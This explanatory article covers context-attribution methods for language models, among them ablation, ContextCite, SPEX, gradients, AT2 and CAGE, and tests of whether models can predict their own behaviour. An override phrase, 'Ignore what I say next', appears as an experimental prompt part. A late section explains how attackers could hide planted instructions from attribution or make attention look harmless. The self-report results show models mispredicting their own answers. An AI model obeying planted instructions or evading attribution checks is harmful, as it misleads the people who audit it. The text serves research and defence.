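Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores against real ablations in two ways. The first measures the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring parts. If removing the top sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop for k = 1 is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.1. A larger drop means that the method found more important parts. By definition, no method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out at k = 1. Larger values of k are needed for cases such as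 two interchangeable documents, where the drop is 0 after removing one and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 after removing both.

The other test takes new random ablations, adds up the scores of the parts that remain in each, and checks whether these sums put the ablations in the right order. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual probability | Actual rank |
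|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A and C | 2.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B and C | 1.7 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of ablations and D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here two of the four ablations are off by one rank each, so D = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this correlation the linear datamodeling score and report high values for ContextCite on all three collections.

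A high rank correlation doesn't rule out interactions, though. In the two-document example, scores of 0.4 for each document have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual probabilities, whether the documents are interchangeable or complementary.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that both tests rely on removal, so they can't reveal a weakness in removal itself. A passage may score near zero, like the leaflet on boiling water, merely because the model also learned the fact in training, which can't be removed from the prompt as a document can. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning on texts that also appeared in the context. For Llama 3 8B, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap between the rankings before and after was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods they tested, including ContextCite.

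A passage has less influence when the model can produce the fact without it, so a changed ranking may be correct if the scores are meant to show influence. Trinh and colleagues are interested in support, however, and a score near zero is misleading as a measure of that.

They also propose measuring how much of the accuracy gained from the whole context the top-scoring passages recover on their own, and how much of it is lost when those passages are removed. For Llama 3 8B, the single passage that one Shapley-based method ranked highest recovered 46% of the gain on its own, but removing it reduced the gain by only 6%. Other passages could evidently substitute for it, an inference that requires both numbers.

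### All 8,192 prompts around one sum

When a prompt has few enough parts, researchers can test every combination instead of a sample. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) built prompts that all end in "3+2=". Each prompt begins with one or none of seven short texts, mostly instructions, followed by any selection from ten worked examples, five true and five false. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

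The score is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by its probability after the bare sum, which was 0.38 for Mistral-7B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. A linear formula with one weight per part had an adjusted R² of 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the weights (with the examples added up into two groups) are:

| Part | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.604 | 3.324 |
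| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| All five true examples | 0.401 | 1.371 |
| All five false examples | −1.613 | −1.556 |

Every false example lowered the score in both models. Lauziere and colleagues conclude that misinformation did more harm than correct information did good. The difference is clear for Mistral-7B but small for GPT-OSS-20B. The examples were always in the same order, with the true ones first and the false ones closer to the question, so the effect of their content can't be separated from the effect of their position. In both models, the least harmful false example was "4+3=5", which ends in the token that the score rewards, so part of the effect may come from the models repeating numbers they have just read.

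The instructions had much less predictable effects. A false rule for addition slightly helped both models, while the request to act as a math expert nearly eliminated the correct token, "5", in GPT-OSS-20B. The weights imply that its probability, averaged over all the selections of examples, fell from about 70% without an instruction to about 4% with this one. The score is based only on the first token, so a reply that opened with a few words and then gave the right answer would also score near zero. The request may therefore have changed the form of the reply without making the model worse at arithmetic. "Ignore what I say next" had almost the same effect, which makes this explanation more plausible, but the data aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

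The bare sum provides a simple check on the linear formula, because its score is exactly 1 (its probability divided by itself). The formula's prediction for this prompt is its intercept, which is 1.604 for Mistral-7B and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. In probabilities, the formula predicts 61% for Mistral-7B, where the true value is 38%, and 73% for GPT-OSS-20B, where the true value is 22%. Lauziere and colleagues nevertheless treat the intercept as the bare sum's score and calculate percentages from it. By this calculation "2+2=3" lowers Mistral-7B's score by 36.5%, but the same weight is a 58.6% fall from the true score of 1. The formula also gives GPT-OSS-20B a score of −0.48 for the math-expert request combined with "1+3=2", although a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

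Lauziere and colleagues also compared the weights with Shapley values, adjusted to allow only one instruction at a time. They take the correlations, 0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B, as validation. This is weak evidence, because the weights and the Shapley values both average the same differences between prompts with and without a part, and only the weighting differs. In the two-document example, they agree perfectly even though the formula is wrong in every row.

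The p-values, most of them below 0.0001, deserve similar caution. A p-value usually describes how easily chance could produce an effect in a random sample. This experiment used no random sample because it covered every possible prompt in the design, and the score is a calculated probability. The formula's errors come from its shape, not from random noise. The effects might differ for other sums, wordings or orders of examples, and p-values from a single sum cannot be used to determine whether they do.

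Adding terms for interactions among up to four examples raised the adjusted R² to 0.846 for Mistral-7B and 0.802 for GPT-OSS-20B. In a separate version that kept only the most significant terms, most interactions between two false examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B), so two false examples together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Lauziere and colleagues didn't include interactions between instructions and examples, which may be why the fit improved less for GPT-OSS-20B. Once an instruction has pushed the probability of "5" close to zero, a false example can hardly lower it further.

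### Finding interactions among many parts

The six parts of the kettle prompt have only 64 combinations, so a developer can run them all and calculate every interaction exactly. This quickly becomes impossible for longer prompts. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Recent methods therefore assume that only a few interactions matter and try to find them without testing each one.

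| Method | Model calls for about 100 parts | Finds interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | No |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Yes |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Yes |
| All combinations | About 10³⁰ | Yes, exactly |

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, chooses the ablations using an error-correcting code, which telecommunications systems use to recover messages from noisy signals. The code makes each important interaction leave a recognizable pattern in the scores. SPEX works for up to about 1,000 parts. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

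SPEX can also help explain errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Scores for individual words attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the familiar puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to that puzzle instead.

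Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model calls needed by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a large group of parts interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits a set of them to the results of random ablations and extracts the interactions from the trees. For n parts, it used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model calls. Its predictions for new ablations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a lasso formula without interactions, and the lasso's accuracy stopped improving as the number of ablations grew. The trees do less well when a large group interacts but its subgroups don't. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of scores.

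The newest of these methods is ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). It also fits trees, but calculates their interactions faster and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Thies and colleagues report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, only some of which involve language. The correction is reliable for the scores of single parts but can make the scores of larger interactions less accurate. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of ablations is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is the size of the largest groups being scored. For groups of up to three among 100 sentences, that means far more than 10,000 model calls.

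It is hard to check whether such methods find the right interactions, because nobody knows the true ones in a real prompt. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tried to create known interactions by planting invented words in the training data of a model that classifies requests. One word determined a category by itself, two others were interchangeable, and another two determined a category only together. The model followed all three rules with at least 96.8% accuracy, but each word of the pair that should have worked only together also had a clear effect alone, so the model hadn't learned that rule as intended. This left only the interchangeable words as a usable test. Interaction scores that average over many combinations detected that these words were redundant, even when the model's outputs were rounded, but a Bayesian method did not.

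## Cheaper estimates for long prompts and long answers

An assistant that searches a large archive can easily put 500 passages into one prompt. Using leave-one-out to find which passages produced the answer takes 501 versions of the prompt, the complete one and one for each missing passage. If the model returns only text and the developer samples 100 answers from each version, the total is 50,100 answers. With log-probabilities, one run per version is enough, but the 500 shortened prompts still contain 499 passages each. The model therefore processes 249,500 passages to explain an answer that took 500. The computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, since twice as many passages need twice as many runs and each run is twice as long.

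### Shortcuts that keep leave-one-out as the goal

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) aims to approximate leave-one-out scores with much less computation. It first reduces computation by avoiding repeated work. The model computes each position only from the text up to that point, so two prompts that share their first 399 passages have the same internal results for those passages. Software can store these results and resume where the prompts diverge, which cuts the computation by about half and changes nothing except rounding.

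The second shortcut is a coarse-to-fine search. The developer removes whole groups of passages, then tests single passages only within the highest-scoring groups. In the third, the large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family computes how probable that answer is under each ablation. A more careful variant uses the small model only to make a shortlist, which the large model then rescores.

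Liu and colleagues' formulas give these savings for 500 passages and a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Shortcut | Passages processed | Saving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249,500 | – | – |
| Stored results | About 125,000 | 2 times | Nothing |
| 50 groups of 10, keeping the best 2 | 24,880 | 10 times | A group's score is close to the sum of its passages' scores |
| Stand-in with 8 billion parameters | 249,500, all by the small model | 9 times | Both models depend on the same passages |
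| Stand-in picks 10, large model rescores them | 249,500 by the small model, 90 by the large one | 9 times | The important passages reach the shortlist |

Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions with Llama models on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the summed scores of their sentences. The stand-in's scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 when the stand-in had 8 billion parameters and at 0.88 when it had 1 billion. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sentences that most influenced the large model's answer, so the other 15% never reached the second round. Storing results made the calculation 1.6 times faster in practice. Combining shortcuts made it more than 300 times faster, so explaining an answer took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

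These shortcuts gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than attention weights, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite on all three question-answering collections in the study. But the study measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, which favours methods designed to imitate it. ContextCite ablates many sentences at once and can detect effects that leave-one-out misses. A coarse-to-fine search can also worsen the problem of repeated text, because it may discard two groups in the first round if both contain the same decisive fact. Two passages in one group can cancel out if one supports the answer and the other opposes it.

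Other methods need fewer runs because they use earlier results to choose the next ablations. *TracLLM* prunes the context during its search and can use various existing scores, including Shapley values, to decide what to keep. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues update an estimate of every passage's influence after each ablation. They then choose the next ablation by a random draw that favours passages that look influential or whose influence is still uncertain. The method needs only log-probabilities, so it works with hosted models whose interface provides them.

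### Gradients and why they miss large changes

A gradient scores all 500 passages with one run forwards through the model and one backwards. Each token enters the model as an embedding. The gradient is the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to each number in the embedding, and multiplying the slopes by the size of a change predicts its effect:

estimated influence of a part = sum over its tokens of slope × (embedding − embedding of the replacement)

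This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the original token to its replacement. That works for tiny changes, but removing a passage is a large one. Suppose the refusal in the kettle prompt has a logit of 5 with the policy and −1 without it, or probabilities of 99.3% and 26.9%. Removing the policy then lowers the log-probability by 1.31. The slope of a log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p, which is only 0.0067 at the starting point. For the 6-point drop in the logit, the gradient therefore predicts a fall of 0.04, which is about thirty times too small. Because the slope is flattest where the model is most certain, a gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of the passage that made it certain.

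Some versions also drop the sign of the slopes. The gradient score that Liu and colleagues tested, for example, uses only their size, so it can show that an answer is sensitive to a passage but not whether the passage supports or opposes the answer.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over many points between the replacement and the original. In the example, the average slope is about 0.22, and multiplying it by 6 gives the correct 1.31. The method needs a forward and a backward run for each point, and most of the points lie between real tokens, where the model has had no training. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) compared a 20-step version with plain sentence ablation. Its RISE test masks the top-ranked sentences one by one and measures the area under the curve of the answer's probability, so a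 lower score is better. On questions that need several steps, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and ablation 0.34 with Llama 3 8B. On arithmetic problems with the smaller Llama 3 3B, integrated gradients did slightly better, scoring 0.26 against 0.29.

*DeltaTrace* runs the model on the complete prompt and on a version with all the passages masked, with no points in between. It then works backwards through the model, using the straight-line slope between the two runs at every operation. Inside an attention head, the weight and the value can both change. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.3. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its own change times the average value (0.3 × 2 = 0.6) and the value with its own change times the average weight (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). These credits equal the Shapley values for the two changes. The token scores add up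 to the effect of masking all the passages, but each score is a share of that joint effect and may differ greatly from the effect of removing that token alone.

With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The test probably favors DeltaTrace because it masks text with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its masked run.

### The dispute over attention weights

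Attention weights take even less computation, because the model already computes them while writing the answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they explain anything. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarizes the case against them. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. The two researchers could also often manipulate the weights without changing the output much. If very different weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to claim that the original weights explain it.

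Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that this depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had made up the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas in a real model the weights come from training along with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different weights. This sometimes worked, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler network. They concluded that the earlier experiments hadn't ruled attention out as an explanation.

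Both sides worked with small text classifiers, while a current language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads. The poor correlation between attention weights and gradients is also weaker evidence than it seems, because gradients are estimates too and may be the inaccurate ones. Ablation is a better test. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, also in 2019, set attention weights to zero and found that the size of a weight did predict the effect, although gradients predicted it better. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, credit the debate with moving the field towards experiments that intervene in the model.

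If influence means the effect of an ablation, experiments can test whether attention weights indicate it. In the ContextCite experiments, the answer differed between models.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging treats all heads alike, although they have different functions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry illustrate this with a football report and a question about kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. In Phi-3.5-mini, one head gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

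Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient:

score of a part = sum over heads of coefficient × attention from the answer to the part

An invented example with two heads shows the difference this can make:

| Part | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Coefficients 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Policy document | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

The coefficients come from ablations, which AT2 needs only during training:

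1. Take 2,000 example prompts, let the model answer them and record every head's attention from the answer to each prompt token.
2. Make 32 random ablations of each prompt. Every token has an even chance of staying, and the software blocks attention to the others in all layers.
3. Compute the logit of the original answer under each ablation.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with those logits.

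For a new answer, the developer multiplies the attention weights by the finished coefficients and needs no ablations. Computing a score this way takes less than half the time of a single run of the model, even if the software didn't save the attention weights and has to recompute them. Training takes about 64,000 runs, while ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 requires less total computation after roughly 2,000 answers.

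Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four collections of questions and news stories, using the two ablation-based tests from the ContextCite study. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations. It consistently beat gradients and averaged attention, and averaging did badly on the Phi model. AT2 worked about equally well whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection of instructions, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers more than keeping the passages ContextCite selected with 32 ablations.

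Both sides of the 2019 dispute were therefore partly right. Raw attention can be badly misleading, but the weights do contain information about influence, and a simple formula fitted to ablation results can extract it. The formula has the same limits as any method that gives each part of the prompt a single score, so it can't show that two passages are interchangeable. It also requires access to the model's internals, and a developer who switches to another model has to fit new coefficients.

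### Answers that follow long reasoning

Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, which makes influence harder to trace. In the kettle example, the model might first write "The kettle arrived 41 days ago, so the return period is over" and then answer "No". If a developer deletes the tool result but leaves this sentence in place, the answer will hardly change, because the sentence states when the kettle arrived. The tool result would seem to have little influence even though the refusal depends on it.

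The alternative is to let the model write new reasoning after each ablation. This measures the total effect, but every ablation may require thousands of new tokens, and the reasoning varies from run to run. Researchers therefore usually record the reasoning once. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that also process images, recorded one answer from each model to every question, in up to 2,048 tokens, and applied all the methods it compared to that same recording. This makes the comparison fair, but the total effect then has to be calculated rather than measured.

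The calculation follows the influence through the recorded text. Call the tool result A and the policy B. Suppose the reasoning sentence rests 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while the answer rests 0.8 on the reasoning sentence and 0.2 directly on B:

A: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

B: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28

A affects the answer only through the reasoning, so B would get all the credit if we used only the answer's own scores. Most of the credit goes to A once the calculation includes the reasoning.

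Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this for answers of any length. It applies some existing attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring all the text before it, including earlier reasoning. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that they add up to one. The results form a table M with a row for each sentence and a column for everything the sentence could depend on. The total influence along all paths is:

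M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. M contains the direct influences, M² the paths through one intermediate sentence, M³ those through two, and so on. The sum comes to an end because a sentence can depend only on earlier text. In the example, the 0.72 comes from M² and B's direct 0.2 from M.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding it to five existing methods on each. For arithmetic problems, they inserted irrelevant sentences and counted how many of the relevant ones received a roughly even share of the credit. CAGE raised this number in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With plain ablation on Qwen 3 4B, for example, the proportion of relevant sentences that received such a share rose from 19% to 44%. The measure assumes that all the relevant sentences matter equally, which isn't true of every problem.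 In ablation tests, CAGE improved the results in every comparison, by an average of 11% on fact listing and multi-step questions and 16% on arithmetic. Some of these improvements are too small to mean anything, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

In one test, a model had to list three of five facts, and the researchers asked what had influenced the second and third items. Direct scores pointed to the two facts the model had copied for those items. CAGE also assigned influence to the fact the model had listed first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used.

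CAGE's simplifying assumptions limit what its numbers mean. Removing the negative scores hides any passage that made the answer less likely. Because each row must add up to one, earlier text always receives full credit for a sentence, even when the sentence comes mostly from what the model learned in training. For example, a leaflet on the boiling point of water could get a large share even though deleting it would change nothing. A share of 0.72 for A also doesn't mean that removing A would flip 72% of the answers. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. They report that CAGE became much less faithful without the first two assumptions.

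Building the graph takes about one run per passage or sentence, because a run with one passage missing gives the probabilities of all the later sentences at once. For 500 passages and 100 sentences of reasoning, that is about 600 runs. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), also keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of units. It uses only log-probabilities, and its scores predicted the effects of removal better than other methods' scores did on five datasets and four reasoning models. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back turn by turn through an agent's conversation, using attention-based scores for each step.

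FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), scores whole stretches of an answer together and then traces the important reasoning back towards the prompt. In the paper's own tests, it was over 130 times faster than existing methods, and a single step back through the reasoning made the scores more faithful. DeltaTrace treats the reasoning and the answer as one text to be explained. On mathematics problems, it had a clearly better RISE score than FlashTrace (0.23 against 0.35, where lower is better) and took about the same time, roughly 11 seconds for 16 examples. But a final "No" contributes only a few of the thousands of log-probabilities in such a text, so DeltaTrace's scores mostly describe what shaped the reasoning. Both methods struggled when a question asked for eight items from a long text. The top 10% of tokens included only 14% of the relevant ones with DeltaTrace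 and 8% with FlashTrace.

### When someone wants the scores to be wrong

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to distort the result. Jain and Wallace's experiments show that attention weights can change while the output stays nearly the same, so someone who controls the model could in principle make its attention look harmless. Someone who controls only a web page can't do that, but can still hide an instruction from leave-one-out by repeating it. If a small stand-in model picks the shortlist, it may also miss text that influences only the large model.

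*AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights to find planted instructions and false facts in long contexts, and reports significantly better results than earlier methods. Good results on known attacks don't guarantee good results against an attacker who has studied the method. Anyone making a decision based on the scores, such as a security team that wants to block a source, should first confirm them with ablation.

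### Choosing a method and checking its result

A prompt with a dozen parts needs only 13 versions for leave-one-out, so there is little reason to estimate anything. For 500 passages, the choice depends mainly on what the model makes available and how many answers need explaining:

| Situation | Method to try first | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns only text | Coarse-to-fine ablation with flip rates | 72 versions of the prompt, or 1,440 answers at 20 samples each |
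| The interface can score a given answer | ContextCite or the bandit method | 32 to 256 runs for ContextCite |
| Open weights, few answers to explain | Coarse-to-fine ablation with a stand-in model | About 72 runs of the small model |
| Open weights, thousands of answers | AT2 | Less than one run, after 64,000 for training |
| Long reasoning before the answer | An attribution graph | About one run per passage and reasoning sentence |

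For low stakes, such as highlighting likely sources for a reader, the estimate may be enough. Otherwise a few ablations of the real model can check it:

1. Delete the ten highest-scoring passages together. If the answer survives, either other passages or the model's own knowledge can replace them, and the search has to continue in the remaining text.
2. Keep only those ten and delete the other 490. If the answer changes, something important is missing. If it is a single passage, restoring half of the remaining candidates at a time will find it in about nine rounds.
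3. Delete some low-scoring passages one by one, chosen at random, to see whether the method has overlooked any.

The model should write new reasoning in each of these checks, since the old reasoning may contain the information that the developer just deleted. Drawing 100 samples each for the complete prompt and the first two checks takes 300 answers instead of 50,100. The third check is the weakest, because even if 20 random deletions have no effect, up to 14% of the low-scoring passages (68 of the 490) could still affect the answer, at 95% confidence.

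## Asking the model which part mattered

The easiest way to find out which part of a prompt mattered would be to ask the model, since this takes only one extra answer. For the kettle prompt, a model would probably name the tool result and the returns policy, and it would be right. But anyone who had read the prompt could guess the same two parts without seeing how the model behaves. Self-reports can replace measurement only if they also agree with ablation results in less obvious cases.

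Zeng and colleagues tested this with nine types of question about a model's own behaviour, which they call self-modeling. They took prompts from four existing collections: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short programming tasks), WildGuardTest (harmful and harmless requests) and BBQ (questions that test for social bias). They tested each of the 18 models in five runs with 25 prompts from each collection. The researchers first recorded what the model did, for example with and without an edit, and then asked it about that behaviour in a separate query. They judged its replies against its own sampled answers.

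### Why a score of 0.95 can mean nothing

Suppose that an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases. A model that always predicts "no change" is then right 95% of the time without looking at the prompt. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that ignores the individual example:

skill = score of the self-reports − score of the best dummy predictor

The dummy always gives the single most successful reply for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the model's average for numerical ones. In the example, always predicting "no change" has a skill of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The maximum skill is 1, and a negative skill means the self-reports did worse than the dummy.

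The best average skill among the 18 models was 0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1. Size was a poor guide, since Qwen3.5-4B did about as well (0.08) as Llama-3.3-70B (0.06). For three smaller open models, the individual results were:

| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
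| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Which part, if removed, changes your answer most? | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| How confident did you say you were? | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| How often will your answer have a certain feature? | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| What will your full answer be? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
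| Write an edit that changes your answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last two questions require free-text answers, for which the dummy scores zero by definition. These two questions account for all the positive skill in the averages. Over the other seven, the averages are −0.10, −0.01 and −0.03, so these three models did no better than a dummy based only on their general habits.

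A self-report can be useful even when its skill is negative. If five of 100 edits change the answer, and a model names those five plus ten others, it is right about 90 edits, which gives a skill of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. But a developer who tested only the 15 named edits would still find all five that change the answer.

The question about removed parts is the closest to leave-one-out. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.81 on it, and the score stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 when the researchers reworded the question. This is a raw score with no dummy subtracted, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.03 in the table. Ties also raise the score. If no removal changes the answer in 60 of 100 prompts, all three parts tie and every reply to those 60 is correct. Guessing among three parts would get about 13 of the other 40 right, for a score of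 about 0.73.

### Predicting what a careful solver would do

A self-report can go wrong even when the model understands the task, as in the arithmetic problem with the misleading statement. The problem asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds and the total is 623, but the added remark gave Alex's recorded weight in this dataset as 497. This led GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 622. Claude Opus 4.7 gave that answer in only three of ten trials.

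When the researchers showed all three models both versions of the problem, each predicted that its answer would stay the same because it would rely on the stated relationship and not on the remark. GPT-5.5 had done that in only one trial and Gemini in none. Opus's prediction counted as correct because most of its answers were still 623, but the nearly identical explanations, which describe how someone ought to solve the problem, suggest that none of the three predictions drew on the model's own behaviour.

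Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes on other questions, including the jigsaw puzzle. For one programming task, it estimated a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, mainly because it expected to use max(). Only one program in five used them. For a question about social bias, the researchers told it which answer counted as correct, and it gave itself a 60% chance of choosing that answer. It chose a different one in all five trials. These cases don't show how common such errors are, because Zeng and colleagues picked them to illustrate failure.

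The cause can also be a detail that few people would think to mention. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had one model look for odd behaviour in another model's answers to real user prompts and investigate it by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as those names suggest. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. In another case, a light comedy became a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

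### What training improves

Models can learn to answer such questions better. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question 16 times and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. A reply scored up to one point for matching the model's measured behaviour and another half point for following the required format. The training questions came from roughly 100 other datasets, and most of the reference answers were based on the model's behaviour before training.

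| Skill before → after training on all question types | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine questions | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Which part, if removed, changes your answer most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |

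The average rose in all three model families, although Qwen3-8B's gain was within the margin of error. On the two questions about whether an edit would change the answer, no model did better than the dummy after training, and GPT-OSS-20B lost the small advantage it had. Training only on the question about removed parts worked better for that question, with a skill of 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.14 for GPT-OSS-20B, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed at zero.

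Part of the improvement came from the models giving valid replies more often, not from better self-knowledge. Before training, they often failed to give a valid reply, for example because they used up the permitted length on reasoning, and invalid replies got the worst possible score. Zeng and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the rise in the raw scores between valid formatting and better content. Better content accounted for 88% of Qwen3-8B's small gain, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

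Karvonen and colleagues had better results with a narrower task. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to judge claims that a particular edit would change something the model had just done. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source. But they did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider, without this training. The trained models may therefore have learned how language models generally behave without gaining any insight into themselves.

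### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Researchers call the alternative privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection* (2024) introduced what is now the usual test, which trains model A and a second model on the same records of A's behaviour. If A then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it may be using information that isn't in the records.

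Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that neither had an advantage in explaining itself. Zeng and colleagues had mixed results. After training on questions about how likely an edit is to change the answer, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each explained their own behaviour better than the other model did (0.13 against 0.07 for Qwen's behaviour, 0.13 against 0.09 for GPT-OSS's). But when Qwen was paired with Llama, it could explain even Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The researchers conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour is being explained. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

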